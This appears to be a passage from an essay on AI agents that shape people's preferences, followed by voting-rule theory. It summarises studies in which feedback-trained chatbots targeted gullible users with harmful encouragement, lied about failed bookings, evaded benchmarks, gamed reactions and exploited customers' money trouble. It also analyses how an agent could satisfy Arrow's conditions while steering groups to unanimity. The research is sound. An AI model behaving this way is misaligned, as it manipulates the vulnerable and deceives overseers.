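The planner in *Optimal interventions in opinion dynamics on large-scale, time-varying, random networks* (2025) spends its budget to raise the average opinion over a fixed period, whether or not people's opinions end up closer together.

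### A chatbot that singled out 2% of its users

In these models, the planner has a list of prices or opinions. A chatbot has no such list, but it can pick up signs of who is easy to win over. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model trained on the approval of simulated users learns to use those signs.

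The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They trained the model on these examples, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. They did this in four settings.

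| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A temptation such as gambling, drinking or theft | Encourage the user to give in |
| Booking assistance | A request for a ticket or table, which the booking tool fails to complete | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Doubt about whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks and nudge the user toward it |
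| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could earn a good rating. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people would value an honest answer, so they added users who rewarded sound advice. The model saw a short background for each user, and the backgrounds of gameable users suggested they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while responding appropriately to the vast majority.

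The model could pick out gameable users without being told that they were gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the only clue was the user's favorite color, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behavior faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model could tell users apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Training on approval can thus teach a model to identify the people who are easiest to win over from any trait that tends to distinguish them, even if nobody tells it to look for them.

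Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behavior. Adding standard safety examples did little, even when these made up three-quarters of the training data. They then used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting, and in booking assistance the filter backfired. The model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The filter often failed to flag this as harmful.

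Two standard tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and one for toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. Models trained with only gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. Safety examples improved the test scores without removing the harmful behavior in therapy conversations. These tests average over many ordinary prompts, so they are poor at detecting behavior that only one user in fifty sees.

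The experiment is evidence about which users an agent would target, but not about whether it would homogenize their preferences. The users were simulated, and some of the settings were artificial, such as a booking tool that never works. Each user also received separate replies, so satisfying one user never interfered with satisfying another. Users' approval rose, but their agreement with one another did not. The therapy model mostly endorsed urges that users already had, and a chatbot that agrees with both socialists and the far right does not bring their views closer together. Williams and colleagues call the behavior "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences.

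### Real feedback and hidden goals

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to earn heart reactions from real users, who give them to about one message in a thousand. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the most strongly trained version earned 28% more hearts than the baseline. The increase was greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. That version's helpfulness score fell by about 16%, and it began ending conversations needlessly, because users tend to leave a heart when they say goodbye. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

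The pressure to please therefore had the most effect in emotional conversations, where one might expect to find more vulnerable people. But Han and colleagues compared types of conversation rather than types of user, so their test can't show whether the model treated vulnerable people differently. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chatbots already in public use, reports a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings. Users often gave them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The chatbots' developers did not train directly on such signals and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

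In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for the incentive in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About one in 300 of the 1.5 million conversations they examined showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those in which the assistant risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. A system trained on the raw ratings would have some incentive to produce more of them.

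That reason was considerably weaker at the next step in training, where developers usually use a scoring function fitted to people's judgments, not the raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues used one such function, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 test prompts. This selection did not much change how common disempowering replies were. The severely vulnerable group is also about one-sixth as common as the smallest gameable group in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, who saw little sign that targeting faded as the group shrank but did not test a group that small.

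Current models can also target vulnerable people when a business gives them a goal. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer assistants in 540 invented situations. Each model first recommended one of two options, and was then told to get the customer to take the other. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by a single sentence, which made the customer either very anxious or calm, or either short of money or not. Fourteen models pushed the option they had been told to sell, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do it.

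In the nine models with downloadable weights, the instruction made replies exploit money trouble 10.4 percentage points more than financial comfort. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. But the models exploited a lack of knowledge slightly less than expertise, and having nobody to talk to made no difference.

Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote, but not whether people would have followed it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) did find, in a trial with 233 people, that AI agents with hidden objectives shifted participants' preferences. Jiang and colleagues also gave the assistants their goal in an instruction instead of having them learn it from feedback. Two of OpenAI's models differed from the rest. GPT-6.1-sol hardly pushed the assigned option. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31% of replies but was less likely to exploit money trouble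 than financial comfort, and it advised one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

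## Voting rules that steer a group toward unanimity

An agent's decisions may change what people want, even if it sends them no messages. The agent can therefore use a voting rule, which picks an option based on people's current preferences, to serve those preferences or to change them.

### A voting rule as a long-run plan

Parkes and Procaccia study such decisions with a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a changing situation. In a social choice MDP, the situation is the preference profile, and the agent's actions are the alternatives it can choose for the group. At each step the agent observes the profile, chooses an alternative and receives a numerical reward that depends on both. People may then change their rankings in response, and the agent faces the resulting profile at the next step.

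Their smallest example has three people and two alternatives, x and y. When the agent chooses x, two of them never change their minds, but the third has an even chance of switching to x if she prefers y. Suppose she and one of the others prefer y. If the agent chooses x against this majority, half the time x will have a majority by the next step.

A policy specifies which alternative the agent chooses in every possible profile. A voting rule does the same, so every voting rule is also a policy, and one can ask how much reward it brings in the long run. The value V of a profile s under the best policy satisfies

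V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

where R(s, a) is the reward for choosing alternative a, γ is the discount factor, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this choice leads to the profile s′. If preferences never change, the agent only has to look for the highest reward now, because the future is the same whatever it chooses. If they do change, it may accept a lower reward now to reach a profile that is easier to satisfy.

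The designer decides what to reward. Parkes and Procaccia suggest that the staff of the advocacy group MoveOn might have a favorite cause and get a reward only when the group supports it. Or the staff might get a reward only for choosing a Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote, since a campaign is more powerful when millions of people are united behind it. This reward is the same whether the cause beats its rivals by one vote or by five million, so the staff would gain from creating a majority but not from winning over the remaining dissenters. Parkes and Procaccia also mention a party leader in the US Congress whose goal is to change members' positions so that they align behind a bill.

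### The best policy that obeys an axiom

The policy with the highest reward may be a poor way of making group decisions. For example, staff with a favorite cause would choose that cause every time, whatever the members thought. Parkes and Procaccia therefore look for the best policy that also satisfies an axiom, a condition that a reasonable voting rule should meet. Their main method works for local axioms, which restrict the choice in each profile regardless of the choices in other profiles. Examples are Pareto optimality, which forbids choosing an alternative when everyone prefers some other one, and Condorcet consistency, which requires choosing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

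For each profile, the algorithm removes the alternatives that the axiom forbids and finds the best policy among those that remain. The number of profiles makes this difficult, since seven people ranking three causes can form 279,936. Parkes and Procaccia reduce the number by sorting people into types whose preferences respond to decisions in the same way. The algorithm then only has to track how many people of each type hold each ranking. If all seven people are the same type, 792 cases remain. With a fixed number of alternatives and types, computing time grows only polynomially with the number of people.

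This is still far too slow to calculate exactly for a group like MoveOn. With five million members of a single type ranking three causes, there are more than 10³¹ possible cases, so the staff would have to work with rough percentages and estimate how members respond to each decision. Parkes and Procaccia suggest using machine learning or marketing research for these estimates, and they argue that even dividing members coarsely into a few types would improve on current practice.

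An axiom can also give the agent a new reason to influence people. Without any constraint, staff with a favorite cause can choose it regardless of what members want. If they may not choose it when another cause is the Condorcet winner, they gain by first supporting other causes that will lead members toward the favorite.

Some axioms concern the whole policy. A policy is dictatorial, for instance, if it gives the same person her first choice in every profile. Parkes and Procaccia also have an algorithm for the best nondictatorial policy, but they point out that a policy counts as nondictatorial if it denies her that choice in a single profile, even one that never arises. An agent that influences preferences can affect which profiles arise, so it could satisfy the axiom formally while giving one person her first choice in every profile that does arise.

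### The alternative closest to unanimity

Some voting theorists had long described voting as a search for the nearest consensus. Under this approach, called distance rationalizability, one first decides what counts as a consensus and how to measure the distance between two profiles. The winner is the alternative that would win in the nearest consensus profile. The idea goes back to Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, in *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, list many rules that fit this description, including these:

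| Voting rule | What counts as a consensus | What the distance measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first choices wins) | Everyone has the same first choice | People who must change their ranking |
| Borda count | Everyone has the same first choice | Swaps of neighboring alternatives, added over all people |
| Threshold rule | Everyone has the same first choice | Swaps by the person who must make the most |
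| Dodgson's rule | There is a Condorcet winner | Swaps of neighboring alternatives, added over all people |
| Kemeny's rule | Everyone has the same full ranking | Swaps of neighboring alternatives, added over all people |

Elkind and colleagues warn that almost any voting rule can be described using some distance if the distance is artificial enough, so such a description is informative only when the distance is natural.

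In most of this work the distances are only a way of comparing profiles, and nobody actually changes their mind. Boutilier and Procaccia built a social choice MDP in which people do. At each step, the agent earns one point for every person whose current first choice it selects. When it selects x, each person who doesn't already rank x first either switches to the nearest ranking that has x on top or keeps her present ranking. If that nearest ranking is at a distance d from her own, the probability that she switches is

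p = (1/γ) × (1/d − (1 − γ))

Boutilier and Procaccia chose this formula so that the agent loses exactly d discounted points, on average, while it waits for a person at distance d to switch. With a discount factor of 0.9, a person at distance 1 is certain to switch after one step, so the agent loses one point. A person at distance 2 has a four-in-nine chance of switching at each step, so the agent loses two discounted points on average.

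Their theorem says that the best policy always selects the alternative with the smallest total distance from unanimity. If dᵢ(x) is person i's distance from ranking x first and there are n people, the value of selecting x at every step is

n/(1 − γ) − Σ dᵢ(x)

The first part is what the agent would earn if everyone agreed with it from the start. The sum is what it loses by having to convert those who don't. The converse of the theorem also holds, so a voting rule is an optimal policy in this model only if it always selects an alternative closest to unanimity.

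The agent never has a reason to replace the alternative it has chosen. When a person comes to rank that alternative, x, first, the total distance between x and unanimity falls by the full amount she had contributed to it. Her distance from ranking a rival first may also fall, but never by more than that, so no rival gains on x. Boutilier and Procaccia note that the agent could therefore select an alternative once and leave it in place while people come around to it.

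The theorem requires a patient agent, with a discount factor greater than 1 − 1/D, where D is the largest distance between any two rankings. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses a total of 10 points for each person who never switches, so every distance in the model must be less than 10.

In a Borda count with n people and m alternatives, each person gives m − 1 points to her first choice, m − 2 to her second, and so on down to zero for her last. An alternative loses one point for each place it stands below the top of her ranking, and it needs one swap for each of those places to reach the top. If K is the total number of swaps needed to put an alternative first for everyone, its Borda score is therefore (m − 1)n − K, a formula that appears in *Distance rationalization of social rules* (2016). Suzuki, Moretti and Ruellé (2026), in *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social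 ranking*, credit Farkas and Nitzan with showing in 1979 that the Borda winner needs the fewest swaps to become everyone's first choice. If the agent loses one point for each swap, the best way to steer the group is thus to hold a Borda count at every step.

Someone who saw only the choices could not tell such an agent from an official who counts votes by Borda's method and doesn't care what people will want next. Halpern and colleagues found that standard AI training resembles a Borda count, but for the same reason, this resemblance is not evidence that the training steers anyone's preferences.

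### Seven members and three causes

Suppose a group of seven supports one of three causes each month. Four members rank them A, B, C, and three rank them B, C, A. The agent earns a point for each member whose first choice it selects. The discount factor is 0.9, and distance is the number of swaps.

| | Cause A | Cause B |
|---|---|---|
| Members who rank it first | 4 | 3 |
| Long-run value if preferences never change | 40 | 30 |
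| Swaps needed to make it everyone's first choice | 6 | 4 |
| Long-run value if preferences follow decisions | 64 | 66 |
| Borda score | 8 | 10 |

If preferences never change, the agent supports A and earns four points a month, worth 40 in total. If preferences follow decisions, the agent supports B, even though most members prefer A at first. It earns only three points in the first month, but A's four supporters already rank B second, so all seven members want B by the second month. B's supporters rank A last and would take longer to win over. In each month the agent supported A, each member who still preferred B would have only a four-in-nine chance of switching.

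Four of the seven members prefer A to each of the other causes, so A is the Condorcet winner. An agent that must obey Condorcet consistency therefore supports A, which remains the Condorcet winner as more members switch to it. The constraint lowers the agent's value from 66 to 64 but doesn't prevent homogenizing. All seven members still end up wanting the same cause, but the three who didn't favor A change their minds instead of the four who did.

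The conflict with majorities arises in other cases too. Plurality and the Borda count are scoring rules, which give each alternative points according to its place in people's rankings. As Elkind and colleagues note, no scoring rule selects the Condorcet winner in every profile. If a scoring rule is the best policy given how hard it is to change people's preferences, the agent will therefore override a majority in some profiles.

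The result depends on how hard people are to convert. If everyone switched after one month, no matter how low they ranked the cause, A would be worth 67 and B still 66, so the agent would follow the majority. B wins only if it takes longer to make people love their last choice than their second. This is plausible for many decisions, but a member who ranks a cause last because she has never heard of it might change her mind quickly. B would still win, 62 to 58, if each swap took twice as long, the same doubling that Boutilier and Procaccia use in their own treatment of the Borda count.

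Boutilier and Procaccia acknowledge that their theorem holds only for the specific patterns of change they constructed, and they call it a proof of concept. In these patterns, the probability of switching depends on the agent's discount factor, which is odd because members have no obvious reason to change their minds at a different rate when the agent is more patient. This dependence matters little in the example, since if the probabilities stay at one and four in nine, supporting B is better than supporting A at any discount factor above 0.45.

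A more serious limitation is that people in the model only move toward the decision. Some supporters of A might resent the choice of B and become more attached to A. If none of them switched, supporting B would be worth only 30, and the agent would have overridden the majority with no benefit. An agent that wrongly expected people to switch could keep overriding the majority for a long time.

### Being persuadable costs voting weight

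Boutilier and Procaccia assume that everyone's preferences change according to the same rule. The following illustration, which is not a published result, drops that assumption. Four people want A, and each would switch to B as soon as the agent selected it. One person wants B and will never switch. The discount factor is again 0.9.

If the agent always selects A, it earns four points at each step, for a total of 40. If it always selects B, it earns one point at the first step and five at every later step, for a total of 46. So the agent selects B, which one stubborn person wanted, over A, which four flexible people wanted. The agent ends up counting those four as satisfied, even though their original preference had no effect on the outcome.

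The agent selects B even if the stubborn person might switch to A, as long as her chance of switching is below one in six at each step. A less patient agent, with a discount factor below 0.75, selects A even if she never switches. Such a rule also rewards people for seeming inflexible, because someone who tells the agent that she might be open to other ideas gives it a reason to choose against her.

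A fairer objective might reduce the incentive to steer people toward unanimity. In *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*, Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer try to maximize the product of people's long-run satisfactions, which is low if anyone gets very little. They point out that Parkes and Procaccia instead maximize total discounted reward and don't make fairness an explicit aim. Suppose two people face the same three options every week. One gives the first person 3 points and the second nothing, another does the reverse, and the third gives each person 1 point. If they take turns getting their favorite, each averages 1.5 points a week, which is better for both than the even split, and neither has to change what she wants.

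In Freeman and colleagues' model, preferences can vary from round to round, but the agent's choices don't change them. When an agent's choices do change preferences, maximizing the product may give the agent an even stronger incentive to steer people than maximizing the sum. In the illustration with five people, always selecting A gives the stubborn person nothing, so the product is zero. Always selecting B gives her 10 points and each of the others 9, so the product is 65,610. Maximizing the product keeps her from being left out by having the agent change what the other four want. Taking turns is no longer useful, because nobody wants A after the agent chooses B once.

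### Choosing what everyone currently dislikes

So far the agent has earned at most one point per person at each step. With this score, it gains nothing by changing a group that already agrees. Kulkarni and Neth allow the amount of satisfaction to change, and the agent may then steer even a unanimous group toward something else.

Parkes and Procaccia use axioms to restrict the agent's choices, whereas Kulkarni and Neth use them to restrict its reward. They require the reward to be higher for alternative x than for alternative y when everyone gets more satisfaction from x, and not to depend on which person has which preferences. The comparison of two alternatives must depend only on people's satisfaction with those two, which is a version of one of Arrow's conditions. It must also stay the same if the zero point of each person's satisfaction scale moves or the unit changes for everyone at once.

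Kulkarni and Neth adapt a 1977 theorem by d'Aspremont and Gevers to show that these conditions hold exactly when the reward ranks the alternatives in each profile by the sum of people's satisfactions. A result like this, which shows that a set of axioms amounts to a particular formula, is called a representation theorem. Kulkarni and Neth then assume that the agent values the future by adding up discounted rewards, and conclude that the best policy maximizes the long-run total of some increasing function of the sum of satisfactions.

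They observe that such a policy will often choose an alternative that everyone currently likes less than another. Suppose that two people value x at 1 and y at 0. If the agent always chooses x, their preferences stay the same and it earns 2 points at each step, for a discounted total of 20 at a discount factor of 0.9. If it chooses y once, it earns nothing at that step, but both people come to value y at 3 and x at 0. It can then earn 6 points at each later step by continuing to choose y, for a discounted total of 54. Any agent with a discount factor above one-third would choose y.

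The two people agree both before and after the change, so it doesn't homogenize their preferences. The agent gains by giving them a preference that yields more points when satisfied. An agent that can increase satisfaction this way has a broader reason to change preferences, and reducing disagreement is only one part of that reason.

Choosing y violates Pareto optimality, and the two pairs of authors disagree about whether that is acceptable. Parkes and Procaccia consider the axiom self-evidently desirable when preferences change. They write that MoveOn's members would be "outraged" if the organization supported a cause that the members had unanimously ranked below another. Kulkarni and Neth accept that the axiom may be compelling for a series of votes, but not when the aim is long-run welfare. By their measure, forbidding y would leave the two people 34 points worse off.

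Kulkarni and Neth's position is easiest to accept when y resembles an investment. Residents may all dislike the month of lamp repairs and still be glad later that the agent ordered them. They might have agreed in advance if someone had explained the benefits. The position is harder to accept when y is no better than before and people have simply acquired a taste for it. The model can't separate these cases because its states contain only preferences, so a better-lit square and an acquired taste both appear as a higher number for y.

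The Pareto axiom forbids both, so it doesn't distinguish between them either. It also forbids very little in a large group. If one member out of five million prefers y to x, the axiom allows the agent to choose y even if all the others object. The members whom Parkes and Procaccia imagine being outraged would probably be about as outraged by that choice.

### Comparing satisfaction before and after a change

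The agent's gain in these examples comes from comparing people's satisfaction under their old preferences with their satisfaction under new ones. In the two-person example, the agent must judge that the 6 points the two people get from y after the change are better than the 2 they got from x before it. Kulkarni and Neth's axioms can't support this judgment, because each concerns only how the reward ranks alternatives within a single profile.

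Suppose, for example, that the reward is instead the sum of satisfactions, minus 5 whenever people hold the new preferences. The deduction applies equally to x and y, so it doesn't affect which of them ranks higher in either profile, and the reward still satisfies all the axioms. But with the deduction, choosing y earns nothing at the first step and 1 point at each later step, for a total of 9. Always choosing x still earns 20, so the agent doesn't change people's preferences.

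Kulkarni and Neth therefore conclude more than their theorem establishes. Their proof shows that the reward agrees with the sum of satisfactions within each profile. They then write the reward as a single increasing function of that sum across all profiles, but this doesn't follow, and the reward with the deduction is a counterexample. Even if the step were valid, the axioms wouldn't determine which increasing function to use. For example, if each point of total satisfaction above 2 adds only 0.01 to the reward, more satisfaction is still always better, but y is worth about 18.4 and x is worth 20.

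The zero point of each person's scale causes a related problem. Within one profile, valuing y at 3 and x at 0 describes the same preference as valuing y at 0 and x at −3, and the axioms treat the two descriptions as equivalent. If the agent uses the second description after the change, it earns nothing at any step by choosing y, and the gain disappears. The position of the zero doesn't affect how the agent compares x with y while people's preferences stay the same, but it can determine whether the agent gains by changing those preferences.

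Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, trace the difficulty to the standard framework for combining numerical measures of well-being, which doesn't distinguish a real change in well-being from a change of measurement scale. They propose a more general framework that explicitly accounts for the scale. An agent using it could at least tell whether a rise from 1 to 3 meant that people had become better off or that someone had started measuring their well-being differently.

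Comparing outcomes across profiles also requires a ranking of combinations, each consisting of an outcome and the preferences people hold when they get it. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2014) develop such a ranking in *Universal Social Orderings*, and it can be used to assess policies that change people's preferences. But anyone who uses such a ranking must defend the additional judgments it rests on, since the preferences in each profile don't supply them.

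Boutilier and Procaccia's score avoids the problem of scales by counting first choices. Each satisfied first choice is worth one point, regardless of who holds it or when they adopted it. The agent therefore has no incentive to change the preferences of people who are already satisfied. For the two people who both prefer x, always choosing x is worth 20, whereas switching them to y is worth only 18 because it loses the first step's points. The agent still has an incentive to homogenize a divided group.

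Counting first choices still compares satisfaction across profiles, because it assumes that a convert's satisfaction is worth as much as that of someone who always wanted the same thing. In the group of seven, suppose that a satisfied convert counts for a fraction w of a point. Supporting A is then worth 40 + 24w and supporting B is worth 30 + 36w, so B wins only if w is greater than five-sixths. At four-fifths, A wins by 59.2 to 58.8, so a modest discount on converts' satisfaction is enough to restore the majority's choice.

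The same assumption underlies the example of the square. If the fifth resident comes to want 22:00, she gets 10 points because the gate now closes at her favorite hour, whether or not she enjoys her evenings more than before. If she still got 6 points of satisfaction from the early closing, measured on the same scale before and after she changed her mind, the total would still be 46, and the agent would have gained nothing by persuading her.

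## What social choice theory assumes about where preferences come from

Social choice theorists usually assume that preferences don't change, so they seldom have to compare satisfaction before and after a change. Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose impossibility theorem set the agenda for the field, states this assumption in a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces. He takes individual values as given and supposes that they are "not capable of being altered by the nature of the decision process itself". He calls this the standard view in economics but notes that Thorstein Veblen and others had called it unrealistic. He adds that if the method of choice could affect people's values, it would be much harder to say what makes one method preferable to another.

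*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats each person's own choices as the result of combining many social influences, instead of starting from given preferences and combining them into a group choice.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) asks whether any rule can turn people's rankings into a consistent ranking for the group. Consistency means that a group that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Arrow adds five conditions:

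1. Wide domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that people might hold.
2. Positive association: if an option rises in people's rankings and nothing else changes, it doesn't lose to anything it beat before.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
4. Citizens' sovereignty: the rule doesn't fix the group's ranking of any two options in advance, whatever people want.
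5. Nondictatorship: nobody's preferences prevail regardless of what everyone else wants.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Positive association, independence and citizens' sovereignty together imply the Pareto axiom, which requires the group to prefer A to B if everyone in it does. Later versions of the theorem often assume this axiom directly. For example, *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) states that any rule satisfying Pareto optimality and independence is dictatorial.

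Arrow's proof for two people starts with a disagreement about A and B. Suppose the rule sides with the first person. If she ranks the options A, B, C and the second person ranks them B, C, A, the group prefers A to B, and it prefers B to C by unanimity. It must therefore prefer A to C, although the second person prefers C to A. By independence, the first person now wins every dispute about A and C. Repeating this step with other rankings shows that she wins every dispute about every pair, so she is a dictator. The rule also can't treat every dispute as a tie. If the rankings are A, B, C and C, A, B, the group prefers A to B by unanimity and is indifferent between B and C, so it must prefer A to C, even though the two people disagree about that pair and the rule requires a tie.

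### What the conditions guarantee when an agent can change rankings

The theorem still holds if an agent can change what people want, because it doesn't depend on how people got their rankings. But its conditions protect people much less than they seem to.

Of Arrow's conditions, independence still matters most when an agent can change people's preferences. Suppose two voters rank four options A, B, C, D and a third ranks them C, D, A, B, as in Arrow's own example with different letters. A wins a Borda count with 7 points to C's 5. An agent that prefers C could persuade the first two voters that B is worse than C, and the third that B is better than A. C would then win by 7 points to 6, even though nobody had changed how they compare A with C. Under independence, the agent could reverse the result between A and C only by changing how somebody compares those two. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule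 out the Borda count because the count satisfies only a weaker form of independence, as Stanford's textbook chapter explains. AI training that resembles a Borda count would have the same weakness.

Positive association is meant to ensure that support never harms an option. This also benefits persuaders, because the rule can't make an option do worse when they persuade people to support it.

Wide domain and citizens' sovereignty are conditions on what the rule would do if people held certain rankings. Arrow describes sovereignty as people's freedom to choose by varying their values, and he objects to rules that make some preferences "taboo". But if a rule would close the gate at 02:00 when all five residents wanted it to, it meets the sovereignty condition even if the agent makes sure that they never want this.

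An agent can satisfy the unanimity condition simply by producing unanimity. If it persuades everyone to prefer 22:00 and then closes the gate at 22:00, it has done exactly what the condition requires. While the residents all agree on something the agent doesn't want, the condition does restrain it, but winning over one of them is enough to lift the restriction. (Whether a long-run planner should obey the condition at all is the point on which Parkes and Procaccia differ from Kulkarni and Neth.)

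The nondictatorship condition applies only to voters, and the agent isn't a voter. Suppose it persuades all five residents to want whatever hour it has picked and then holds a majority vote. No resident is a dictator, since each would lose if the other four disagreed, yet the agent gets its way every night. Arrow contrasts voting with dictatorship, where only one person's will counts, and with convention, where a religious code or a common will settles matters. If we looked only at people's rankings, a group that an agent had made unanimous would look like a society ruled by convention, even though its common will came from the agent.

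### One change of mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* opens with an example in which three people rank three options. From best to worst, the first person ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whatever the group chooses, a majority would rather have something else. If the group votes on one pair at a time, the order of the votes decides the result. For example, C wins if A faces B first, but B wins if A faces C first.

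Any one of the three can end this cycle by swapping her top two options.

| Original ranking of the person who swaps | New ranking | Option that beats both others |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, A, C | B |
| B, C, A | C, B, A | C |
| C, A, B | A, C, B | A |

An agent that tries only to end the deadlock therefore also chooses the winner, because the winner depends on whom it persuades. Afterwards it can truthfully say that a majority prefers that winner to each alternative.

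The agent can decide the outcome without changing anyone's first choice. If the first person comes to rank the options A, C, B, then C beats both A and B. She still likes A best, but C, which used to be her last choice, now wins. People probably hold opinions about their lower-ranked options less firmly than opinions about their favorites, so changing those may be the easier way to decide the outcome.

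An agent that needs a coherent decision can stop after one swap ends the cycle, but one that maximizes satisfaction has a reason to continue until everyone has the same first choice. Suppose each person gets 2 points if the group picks her first choice, 1 for her second and none for her last. Every option is worth 3 points in the original cycle, the winner is worth 4 after any of these swaps, and an option that everyone ranks first is worth 6. Reaching 6 takes three swaps in all, whichever option the agent aims for, so a slight difference in how easily the three people change their minds could determine what they all end up wanting.

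A group can also reach a decision without anyone changing their mind. Halpern and colleagues discuss cycles in the majority preferences of people who rate AI answers, which can arise even when every rater is consistent. One remedy is a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it on average in majority comparisons. In the three-option cycle, it gives each option a one-in-three chance. But a maximal lottery always selects an option that beats every other, so if one swap in a person's ranking creates such an option, its chance rises from one-third to certainty.

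### Agreeing on the question

Arrow thought the way to avoid his impossibility result was to stop requiring the rule to handle every possible combination of rankings. If people's ethical norms are similar enough, some combinations won't occur. In the extreme case, everyone ranks the options identically, so the group's preferences can't form a cycle.

Agreement on principles may not be enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Arrow imagines people who all accept that a change is good if it makes everyone better off by their own tastes, and who all rank the possible distributions of welfare in the same way. The impossibility still arises because their tastes differ.

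A much weaker agreement about the options themselves is enough. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged on one line so that each person has a favorite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of people, the median person's favorite then beats every other option. Suppose the five residents want 22:00, 23:00, midnight, 01:00 and 02:00. In a vote between midnight and 01:00, the resident who wants midnight and the two who want earlier hours all choose midnight. The same three would choose midnight over any later hour, and the three who want midnight or later would choose it over any earlier one.

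These five residents have five different favorites and still get a stable majority decision. The condition in Black's result rules out the cycle, but an agent that maximizes the residents' total score still has an incentive to homogenize their preferences. If each resident loses one point for every hour between the closing time and their favorite, closing at midnight yields 44 points out of 50, and the agent could gain the other 6 by making the residents agree.

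*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes substantive agreement, or agreement on the answer, from "meta-agreement", or agreement on what the question is about. In its energy policy example, people first come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They then place the options in the same order, with coal cheap and dirty, wind clean and expensive, and gas in between. Finally, each person finds a favorite point on that line. A supporter of coal and a supporter of wind can therefore agree on the trade-off and the order of the options while still wanting opposite things.

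Agreement on what the question is can still determine which option wins. With three options on a line, nobody who thinks in terms of that line ranks the middle one last. In the original cycle, every option is somebody's last choice, so no line fits all three people. When the first person changes her ranking to A, C, B, nobody ranks C last. The line A, C, B now fits everyone, and C wins as the compromise. So an agent that influences which option people see as the moderate one can influence which option wins, without anyone changing their first choice.

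This solution also works only in limited cases. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* cites a 2011 survey by Le Breton and Weymark, who found that the restrictions economists usually place on preferences avoid Arrow's problem satisfactorily only when the options lie on one dimension and preferences are single-peaked. If residents had to choose a closing hour and a level of street lighting together, their options would vary along two dimensions, and the solution might not work.

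### What discussion does to rankings

Political theorists have long hoped that discussion would give preferences the structure they otherwise lack. Miller (1992) argued that it tends to make preferences single-peaked. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, argued more generally that deliberation can promote the conditions under which a group escapes the impossibility results. *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections* (2023) uses a common definition, which limits deliberation to changes of preference through persuasion by other participants and excludes manipulation, deception and coercion. An agent that homogenizes preferences to raise its own score would often not be deliberating in this sense.

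List and colleagues tested the hope with nine Deliberative Polls. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, spends a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers the same questions again. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy and Australia's choice of head of state. For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the rankings of the most people and recorded the share of people it fitted.

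| Public attention before the poll | Number of issues | Average share fitting one line before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The average increase over all 13 issues was 0.101, but the chance that two randomly drawn participants had the same first choice rose on only four issues and fell by 0.046 on average. Discussion seems to have helped people see what they disagreed about without bringing them to agree. Still, the option that beat all others changed on eight of the issues over the weekend.

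The share of participants whose rankings fit one line rose by 0.147 among those who knew more at the end and by 0.052 among those who knew less. This suggests that people were learning and thinking rather than just copying the rankings of politicians they liked.

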